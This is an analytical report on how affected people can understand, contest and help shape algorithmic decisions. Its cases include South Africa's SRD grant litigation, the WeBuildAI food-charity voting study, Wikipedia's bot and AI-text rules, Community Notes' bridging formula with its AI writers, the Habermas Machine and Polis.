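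| **Total** | | | **46 of 100** |

> The software estimates whether an applicant will repay. It gives points for each factor, adds them up and approves the loan if the total is at least 50. Your total was 46, so it refused. We would have approved a loan of €9,000, because you would have received 14 points for its size and 52 in total. We would also have approved the €12,000 without the unpaid phone bill, because your total would have been 55. If you tell us the bill is not yours, we will check it with the credit agency.

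If the phone bill belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant now knows that correcting the mistake would reverse the decision. But like a courier, she has only her own data, so she still cannot show that a rule is unfair to a group, for example that counting time in a job disadvantages young people. Many real cases are also harder than this example, because a model with hundreds of interacting variables has no such table of points. The draft warns that comparisons with a different outcome may need additional information.

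### When the explanation is a trade secret

The lender might raise the same objections as the platforms, that competitors could copy its system and applicants could manipulate it. Manipulation would be more serious for some factors than for others. An applicant who asks for €9,000 instead has done nothing wrong, since the lender is willing to lend her that amount. One who overstates her time in the job by a year is lying, but the lender can check this with her employer.

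In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot decide for itself to withhold information by calling it a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. National law cannot impose a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

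Under the Dutch draft, an organisation cannot justify a limited explanation by a general worry about competitors or manipulation either. It has to identify a concrete interest, tell the person that it has withheld something and why, and still explain what the algorithm does. The lender could perhaps leave out the points and state only which factors counted most and what would have changed the result. The applicant would then have to trust the calculation or ask the regulator to check it, and few people will do that over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

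### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. People had to apply online, and the social security agency checked them against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checked with banks how much money had reached each applicant's account that month. Anyone above the income limit, most recently R624, was ineligible. People could appeal online but could not submit new evidence.

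Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit could be a loan or money received for someone else. Suppose a woman earns R300 and her sister sends R400 for their mother's medicine. The bank check finds R700, so she loses the grant, although she has only R300 to live on. The vetting it describes used database matches and a fixed limit, so it resembled Robodebt more than a risk model, despite the word "AI" in the article's title.

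New regulations took effect in April 2022, and within a month applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The vetting contributed to the fall, but so did the income limit, which the same regulations lowered from R595 to R350. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the new limit, and the government agreed in a settlement to raise it to R624.

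The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants then sued over the vetting and several other rules. They did not need the source code, because the regulations listed the checks. They submitted statements from many applicants and a 2021 research report, which found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. The report estimated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. It inferred this from how often people change jobs rather than by counting actual mistakes.

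Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa decided *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* in January 2025. The constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, which the state must realise progressively within its available resources. Twala accepted that the government needs safeguards against fraud and waste, but he did not accept safeguards meant to save money by reducing the number of eligible people who receive the grant.

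He found the online-only rule unreasonable because many of the people the grant is for have no smartphone or internet access, and applicants for other grants can get help at an office. The government had argued that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from their chief, but he considered this argument irrelevant.

Twala also ruled that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money they have a legal right to. The sister's R400 would count as neither. He declared the provisions for the database and bank checks unconstitutional and invalid and, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025), criticised outdated databases and blunt means tests. He also struck down the ban on new evidence in appeals, after the government conceded that the procedure was too narrow. But he let the agency keep asking applicants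 how they support themselves, because the answers help it establish their income.

In March 2025 Twala gave the government permission to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026, *South Africa*) reports that the National Treasury said expanding the grant as ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges questioned whether people who cannot afford a phone should have to apply online.

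The groups that brought the case told the judges that the databases were wrong in 33% of cases and that 99% of appeals failed, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. If applicants cannot submit new evidence, a tribunal will mostly repeat the first result, including any mistakes, so the high failure rate does not show that the original decisions were right.

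The court had still not given judgment on 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the January 2025 win has not yet given applicants the changes that Twala ordered.

### Who has to do the work

Critics of transparency object that it gives more work to the people with the least time, money and expertise. The experience of visa applicants on Reddit supports this objection. Das and colleagues argue that such forums most benefit people with typical cases, and that people with unusual cases find less useful advice there. In the Avola study, civil society staff expected freedom-of-information requests to be too difficult for most citizens. A public register is even less useful to someone who cannot get online to apply for a grant.

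In other cases, by contrast, having to disclose or justify a policy led to change. Black Sash got the income limit raised from R350 to R624. In *Mazibuko*, a 2009 case about free water in Johannesburg, the residents lost, but the city repeatedly revised its policy during the litigation. South Africa's Constitutional Court considered this beneficial and thought that having to defend the policy had exposed its flaws, although it left open whether the lawsuit had caused the revisions.

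These are selected successes, and nobody has counted the disclosures that changed nothing. In both, people had lawyers and a court that could compel the government to answer. De Troya and colleagues report that critics, including Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, want registers to focus on such intermediaries instead of the general public. This makes sense for technical documents, but dropping individual explanations would be a mistake. The groups in the grant case relied on statements from people who knew why the agency had refused them, and an ombudsman can hardly find a pattern if nobody knows enough to complain.

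Agencies can also do some of this work themselves. The city that uses Avola could record how often complaints change a decision, look for repeated causes and publish the figures in the register. This would take staff time, and de Troya and colleagues warn that many municipalities are already short of resources. But a caseworker already handles each complaint, and claimants would not have to do anything more.

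## Can the people affected write the software's rules?

Reversing one applicant's wrong refusal does not change the rule behind it, so the next applicant may have to appeal as well. Some researchers and online communities have therefore let the people affected by a system help write its rules. One of the most detailed attempts took place at a food charity in Pittsburgh.

### A rule built from people's choices

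412 Food Rescue passes on surplus food from shops and canteens. A donor calls, one of the charity's dispatchers picks a recipient such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to spread the food more fairly. But sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

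In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe spending a year putting this question to the people involved. They recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Earlier interviews had shown which factors mattered to such people, and the researchers kept eight they could measure, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the weeks since its last donation.

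Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. From these choices, software learned a model of that person, which gives every recipient a value

*u* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a factor scaled from 0 to 1 and each β is the weight that this person seems to give it. Suppose someone's weights are 0.6 for poverty and −0.4 for travel time. A pantry that scores 0.5 on both factors gets 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. A nearer pantry in a richer area, with 0.2 for poverty and 0.1 for travel time, gets 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08 and ranks just below it. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method assumes that each choice also contains some random error.

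Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. The researchers showed each of them the handwritten rule and the learned model, without saying which was which, and asked which represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. Among the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to new pairs, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. The director of one shelter kept his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

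The two methods produced different policies for one staff member. The rule she wrote herself favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short drives, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She picked the model learned from her choices as the more realistic one. Whoever decides how to ask people for their views can therefore influence the rule before anyone votes.

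### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the available recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Suppose three groups rank recipients A, B and C as follows.

| Group | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | A | B | C |
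| Recipients | B | C | A |
| Volunteers | A | C | B |

A wins with 4 points, ahead of B with 3 and C with 2. If the recipients' votes count double, B wins with 5 points to 4 for A and 3 for C. The winner changes even though nobody has changed their mind, so whoever sets the weights still controls the outcome.

At the charity, the participants decided how much each group's vote would count. All but one of those asked wanted some groups to count for more than others. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave staff the largest share mainly because staff knew the whole operation. The researchers divided each group's share equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation had 3.

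However, the researchers chose whom to ask, and they left out the people who eat the food. The charity had no contact details for these people, and the researchers thought the people eating the food knew too little about how deliveries work. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with their Borda scores and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Nearly all participants wanted a person to make that decision. One pointed out that a computer would never know that a certain recipient loves peaches.

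### What changed at the charity

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations that went to the less-served half of recipients | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
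| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without longer drives. But choosing recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so the even spread isn't evidence that the vote worked. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice would not have produced it. Lee and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with one that the staff had written alone, so the test cannot separate the effect of participation from the effect of using software. The test also checked only whether recipients were open and handled that type of food, while real dispatchers had to find someone who would accept the donation.

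All participants said that being included made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the charity. One volunteer's trust in the charity later fell because the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. These findings come from interviews that the system's builders conducted with people who had volunteered. The staff also learned that some of them favoured large recipient organisations and others medium-sized ones, and that they had overestimated how much volunteers minded a long drive.

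### What became of the system

The charity now uses a simpler tool. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes "Suggested Nonprofits", a ranked list that the platform developed after research with Min Kyung Lee and a colleague. The tool removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not received a donation recently. The description does not mention personal models or a vote. Food Rescue Hero lists the tool among its 2024 updates, five years after the study.

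Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the staff's models had weighted most heavily. The other groups had given need about as much weight. Food Rescue Hero had planned to include data on food insecurity but left them out because some areas it serves don't measure it consistently. That is a reasonable technical explanation, but the result is close to what the disappointed volunteer had feared.

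The tool may still have helped. Ridge, in *People over algorithms*, reports for the platform that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest deliveries now receive twice as many. Some of them would probably have received more anyway, because sites tend to do better after an unusually bad period.

### Arrow's theorem

Another weakness of the Borda count, besides its dependence on weights, is that removing an option can change the winner. Suppose the recipients' votes in the earlier example count 1.8 times as much as the others'. B wins with 4.6 points to 4 for A and 2.8 for C. If C closes for the afternoon, the groups rank only two options, and a first place is worth 1 point. A now wins by 2 points to 1.8, although C was in last place and nobody has changed their opinion of A or B.

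In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no formula can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. It sets three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
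- No single person always gets their way regardless of what the others want.

No rule satisfies all three. The Borda count violates the second, while deciding each pair by majority vote satisfies it but may not produce a ranking. If the volunteers in the table moved C up to first place, one majority would prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem means that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but groups that largely agree may never produce the rankings that cause problems. At the food charity, for example, every group's model favoured short distances and recipients in greater need. Somebody still has to choose which weakness to accept, as did the designers of Community Notes and the Habermas Machine, two systems that combine people's ratings or rankings of texts.

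### Where a vote could enter the making of an AI system

Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences into a group decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use it to identify where people could have a say in making an AI system, starting with whether to build it at all. They match each decision to a kind of voting problem that theorists have already studied.

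| Decision | Voting problem |
|---|---|
| Which tests the system must pass before use | Choose a few items from a long list |
| What score it needs on each test | Combine numbers, for example by taking the median |
| What the training data should contain | Divide 100% among types of data |
| How to label a disputed example | Combine the answers of several annotators |
| Which model design to use | Choose one option |
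| Which values should guide a language model | Choose a set of principles |

The median is useful for setting thresholds because it limits the influence of extreme demands. Suppose five people propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The average is 6.2% and the median is 3%. If the fifth person asks for 50% to pull the result upwards, the average rises to 12.2% but the median stays at 3%.

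Bachmann and colleagues also turn conditions from voting theory into tests for finished systems. One condition is that nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent, as can happen under some voting rules. An auditor could run a system with and without one group's input and count how often the input made the result worse for that group. Equal treatment is a weaker test because a system can pass it by ignoring everyone.

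The paper contains no experiment and does not specify who should count as affected. Bachmann and colleagues think that groups may deserve different weights and that the weights should be set democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. That is better than letting the company set them, but someone still has to choose the council.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's volunteers have had to govern software since the first bot appeared in 2002. A bot is a program that edits pages by itself, for instance to correct misspellings or remove vandalism. Bots can work on a scale no volunteer could match. One of them, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles in various languages by 2013.

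On the English Wikipedia, someone who wants to run a bot files a public request describing the task, and any editor can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, can then allow a short trial. Anyone can inspect the results because Wikipedia keeps a public history of every page. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task. If the bot malfunctions later, any of the site's roughly 800 administrators, who are editors appointed by the community, can block it immediately, just as they can block a person.

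Some Wikipedia bots use models that score how likely an edit is to be damaging, so somebody has to set a threshold. The volunteers who run ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism, decide what share of good edits they will accept it wrongly reverting, then calculate the threshold from that. If they accept 0.1%, the bot wrongly reverts about 100 of every 100,000 good edits. At 0.25%, it catches more vandalism but wrongly reverts about 250. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, supplies a newer tool called Automoderator, but each language community decides whether to use it and how cautious it should be. A police department can also choose its software's threshold, but it leaves that choice to the vendor if it keeps the default.

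### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Language models presented a different problem, because people use them to write text and then post it themselves. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate articles for speedy deletion if they suspected that a language model had written them. It also adopted a guideline against using these models to generate new articles, according to Wiki Education's 2025 review, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder. According to an administrator cited in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), editors had agreed that something had to change, but earlier proposals failed because contributors found them too vague or too rigid.

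On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia editors accepted a stricter rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest small corrections to their own writing and to translate from other language editions. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2. The German Wikipedia had already voted for a stricter ban in February, by 208 to 108. That ban also covers discussion pages, and repeat offenders can be blocked permanently, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

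The editors who voted had good reason to know how much work AI-written text creates. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that editors "were being overwhelmed". The editors could also replace a weak rule within months, whereas the models representing the food charity's participants would have kept voting the same way until someone retrained them. But 42 people decided for a site with far more editors, and for readers who took no part. If a bot reverts a newcomer's first contribution, they may not even know there is a page for objecting to bots.

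### When taking part changes something

Critics say that participatory projects often consult people without giving them power. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, note that most participatory AI projects only inform or consult people. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, left out projects in which people had no documented way to influence decisions. That collection therefore cannot show how common real influence is, even though 39 of its 131 projects are community-led and only six are public consultations.

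Participants helped define the problem in 85 of the projects and took part in governance in 72, but only 16 projects involved them in training a model and nine in developing one. This may be sensible, since a benefit claimant probably has more to say about whom an agency should investigate than about how to fit a model. But training choices can also change the rule, as when a fraud model learns from investigators' past suspicions.

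Organisers can also limit participation by choosing which questions people discuss. For example, asking parents which data a model should use assumes that there will be a model. According to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), earlier participatory studies of child welfare algorithms either collaborated with government agencies or involved only government workers.

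School assignment in San Francisco has a similar limit. Families rank schools and an algorithm assigns the places, but *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that such a list expresses families' needs only coarsely and incompletely, and that preferences are most useful where people have fairly equal power. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) recommends talking to families early, to find mistaken assumptions before they become part of the system, but even a perfect voting rule could not create more places at good schools.

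Small samples are a problem mainly when an organisation treats their views as a mandate from everyone affected. The 23 participants at the food charity were enough to show that the method could work, but not to represent everyone the charity served. All but one of them were white, and at least 14 had a university degree. Taking part also takes time. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, and eight of the 23 dropped out before the end. Wikipedia does not pay its volunteers, although they do much to keep the site usable.

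Not every rule is worth this effort. Lee and colleagues accept that experts can design an algorithm alone if everyone agrees on what it should achieve, such as the shortest drives. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) used theory and experiments to choose the rule for a platform that matches truckloads of rejected food with food banks. It went into use in April 2024, the same year as the simpler tool in Pittsburgh. The researchers still had to decide what counts as fair, and food banks might disagree about that.

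Some of the clearest effects of participation come from people who refused a system. In Boston, software proposed new school starting times meant to reduce racial disparities, but its designers had overlooked things that mattered to families. The community objected, and the city did not adopt the plan. In Arkansas, people who depended on home care fought an algorithm that determined their hours of help. Helped by legal advocates and media attention, they persuaded a state court to invalidate it, but the state took three years to abandon it. *Power to the People?* (2022) counts refusal as a form of participation and cites older adults who declined to help evaluate a technology.

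Cases that reach a court or a newspaper are not typical, and nobody knows how many objections failed. But the people who changed something could usually do more than give an opinion. Wikipedia's administrators can block a bot, and unions that bargain over delivery software can also bargain over pay. The food charity's participants could only advise, and the platform later left out the measure of need that many of them wanted. An agency that wants claimants to have real influence could let a panel of them stop a trial of the software, which would be quicker and cheaper than three years of litigation.

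## What happens when software steers a group's discussion or vote?

Wikipedia's editors can read each other's arguments and count the votes themselves. In Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), volunteers also vote on what readers should see, but a formula determines how much each vote matters. Contributors write short notes, usually with a source, under posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The formula uses these ratings to select the notes that all of X's users see. Only about 9% of notes are selected, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026).

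### The formula behind Community Notes

X launched the feature in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note appeared if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side, so a large enough group could push its notes through. In February 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" formula, which favours notes that people with different views both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked for Twitter, set it out as

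predicted rating = *m* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ·*f*ₙ

A "helpful" rating now counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms mean the following:

- *m* is the general tendency of all contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the generosity of one rater, *u*, compared with the others.
- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness of one note, *n*, after allowing for its raters' generosity and viewpoints.
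- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the rating.

Software searches for the values that come closest to reproducing all the ratings, without anyone entering the contributors' politics. Two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with viewpoint values of opposite sign. In practice, negative values mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

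A note's score is *i*ₙ, and the cut-off is 0.40. Laprevotte confirms that this figure from earlier documentation still applied in November 2026. The note must also have a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 and pass some further checks.

Suppose *m* is 0.4, every rater is equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and all raters have a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Four raters at +1 find note A helpful and one at −1 does not. The formula reproduces these ratings exactly if

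0.4 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.4 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.

Adding the two equations gives 0.8 + 2*i*ₙ = 1, so *i*ₙ = 0.1 and *f*ₙ = 0.5. For note B, four out of five raters in each group choose "helpful". The groups agree, so *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

| Note | Average at +1 | Average at −1 | Average of all ratings | *i*ₙ | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |

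Both notes have the same average, but the formula attributes most of A's support to its raters' viewpoint. Neither note would have appeared under the old 84% rule.

The real calculation is stricter because it also pulls *i*ₙ towards zero, a technique called regularisation. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as giving each note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With *k* real ratings, the score from the example is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 8.97). Note B has ten ratings, so its score falls from 0.4 to about 0.21 and it stays hidden. Even a note that everyone in the example found helpful would need 18 ratings to appear.

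This protects readers from notes that a few friends have approved, but it also means that an extra "helpful" rating can hide a note. Suppose a generous rater normally gives notes 0.7. A rating of 1 from this person is only 0.3 above expectations, which is below the 0.40 that the note needs on average, so a note that has barely passed can then fail. Bachmann and colleagues' proposed test would detect this, because it checks whether taking part makes the result worse for the people who do.

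### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that do appear seem good. X's own team, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. They also cite a 46% drop in reposts after a note appears. However, a subject with so much published medical evidence may be easier to get right than breaking news.

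Speed is a bigger problem. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that displayed notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while the half-life of reposts is about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come halved every six hours, only about 5% would remain after 26 hours, and cutting those by 46% would prevent about 2% of the post's total reposts. A note displayed after six hours would prevent 23%. Some very slow notes raise the average, so many notes would prevent more than 2%, but Laprevotte also cites research in which notes historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement.

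Bertani and colleagues estimate that about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever show one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted a similar system in 2025. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that on Instagram the system covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

A formula that requires agreement across political lines is least useful when one side rejects the evidence. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, a right-wing influencer presented changing vote totals on the Associated Press website as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. The researcher Renée DiResta recounts in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed. The 84%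 rule might not have helped either, since many raters believed the rumour or at least did not want a correction.

The formula may also have changed how contributors behave. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the 2022 switch. Afterwards, contributors' ratings divided them less clearly into two opposing camps, with a measure of this division falling from 0.740 to 0.649. But contributors also became more critical of each other, with the share of negative interactions rising from 0.320 to 0.390, and less predictable about whom they criticised.

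One possible reason for the negativity is that new contributors have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict, and spotting one obvious flaw is less work than checking that every source supports a note. The study can't establish that the formula caused either change, because X was growing and changing in other ways. It is also unclear whether the notes improved. Independent evaluators scored 80 later notes higher on average than 80 earlier ones, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

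### AI joins the note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this division of work and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Outside developers can connect their own AI writers, and X labels the notes they produce as AI-written. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a pilot called Collaborative Notes, in which contributors also suggest changes to an AI's draft and the AI can revise it.

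Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown per day had risen 86% by September 2026. The company's own AI, the Community Writer, proposed 41% of notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those shown. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that showed one.

It is harder to tell whether AI writes better notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, examined all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The gap was wider for political notes, at 15.8% against 5.7%. But AI writers work from a list of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, so the choice of posts probably explains some of the gap.

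Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer for three months and collected 108,169 ratings. X showed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes, the reverse of Purnell's result. The AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, and the formula penalises notes with fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters on the left, centre and right all gave the AI's notes a higher share of helpful ratings, with the smallest advantage on the right.

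AI has not made the verdicts much faster, because AI and human notes both depend on human raters. In Purnell's data, the median wait among notes that got a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. When raters rejected an AI note, they said half the time that the post had not needed one. They made this complaint about 42% of the time when they rejected a human note, and more often objected that it missed key points.

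Human raters still make the final decision, but software now influences what reaches them. Before the Community Writer drafts a note, a model predicts whether the post will eventually display one. Only 17.1% of posts in the largest candidate feed pass this filter. Filtering reduces the feed's coverage of posts on which a human-written note appeared from 73.4% to 55.8%. Another model tracks the ratings on each proposed note and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if it is unlikely to succeed.

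Miller and colleagues have a good reason for this, since volunteers have limited time and the Community Writer uses only 22% of their ratings. But a prediction about what people will agree on now helps determine which questions they vote on. Human writers can fill some of the gaps. Of the posts with displayed notes, 30% had no AI-proposed note, and people wrote the notes for those.

The writers are also less varied than you might expect from their number. DiResta found that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate the system. The Community Writer's notes must pass the same public formula as everyone else's, so X cannot publish whatever it likes. Even so, X controls that formula and now writes about half of the notes that are chosen.

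### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes a text on behalf of a whole group, whereas Community Notes selects from texts that individuals have proposed. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his theory of public discussion.

The process starts with a small group, typically five people, and a political question such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements the group might endorse, and a second model, called a reward model, predicts how each person would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings. It compares the drafts in pairs and uses the size of the majorities to settle cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats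 A.

The participants then read the winning draft and write criticisms, which the models use to produce and rank revised statements. The participants judge the result. Like the food charity's algorithm, the system runs a vote among models of people, but it bases its first predictions about a person on a written opinion instead of dozens of choices.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. Researchers recruited participants to reflect the British population for only one part of the study, a virtual citizens' assembly, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls the whole group a representative sample. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform an experienced chair.

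Participants' views also moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of the work that the machine's revised statements included points from dissenters, so it did not achieve this just by siding with the majority. But nobody had to act on the statements. A group that agrees on a paragraph about immigration in an online study may find it harder to agree on a law that will affect its members.

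The kind of agreement the machine finds also matters. A follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation, even if they do not deeply believe them. For example, two people could accept that "any change to the voting age should come with better civic education" while disagreeing completely about the change. The paper suggests using such statements to clarify what remains in dispute before a vote or negotiation, which is more realistic than expecting the machine to settle the matter.

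*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study, on how information about AI affects people's willingness to take part, and concludes that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. AI mediation could therefore discourage some people from taking part, even though it is meant to include more of them. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants also still have to read, write and return for another round. It proposes AI delegates to do this for them, which raises other problems.

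### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis, an open-source discussion tool, is older and simpler than the Habermas Machine. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to each other, so they have little chance to quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights the statements that all groups tend to support. It also shows where the groups disagree, while the Habermas Machine gives participants a single statement.

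Its best-known public use is vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic-minded programmers and Taiwanese officials set up in the mid-2010s. In 2015 it took up the dispute over Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but people in both groups agreed on matters such as passenger insurance. Officials, Uber and taxi representatives then discussed the results at a public meeting, and the government drew on them when it wrote new rules.

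| System | What people contribute | What the software does | What the audience sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Notes and ratings | Selects notes and, since 2025, also writes many of them | The notes that pass |
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, criticisms and rankings | Writes and ranks group statements | One statement |
| Polis | Statements and votes | Groups the voters and ranks the statements | Points of agreement and disagreement |

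The Taiwanese case is better evidence of political influence than the British experiment, because a government changed its rules afterwards, but it is weaker evidence about the software, because nobody ran the same consultation without Polis. The public meeting may have mattered as much as the voting. The participants had also chosen to take part online, and the government did not have to adopt what they agreed on.

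### Who decides what counts as agreement?

All these systems look for agreement, so somebody has to define agreement first. Suppose 100 residents discuss traffic in a town centre, and software sorts them by their votes into a group of 60 and a group of 40. The table compares three ways to find the statement with the most agreement. Polis multiplies the groups' levels of support. The table leaves out Polis's correction for small numbers of votes.

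| Statement | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Share of all residents | Groups multiplied | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars every day | 100% | 25% | **70%** | 0.25 | 25% |
| Ban cars at weekends | 80% | 50% | 68% | **0.40** | 50% |
| Close one street to cars | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | **60%** |

The daily ban wins under a simple count, the weekend ban wins under multiplication, and closing one street wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied group. All three rules are defensible, so whoever chooses the rule may be choosing the policy. The way the software groups people also matters, because splitting the large group in two would make its opinion count twice in the multiplication.

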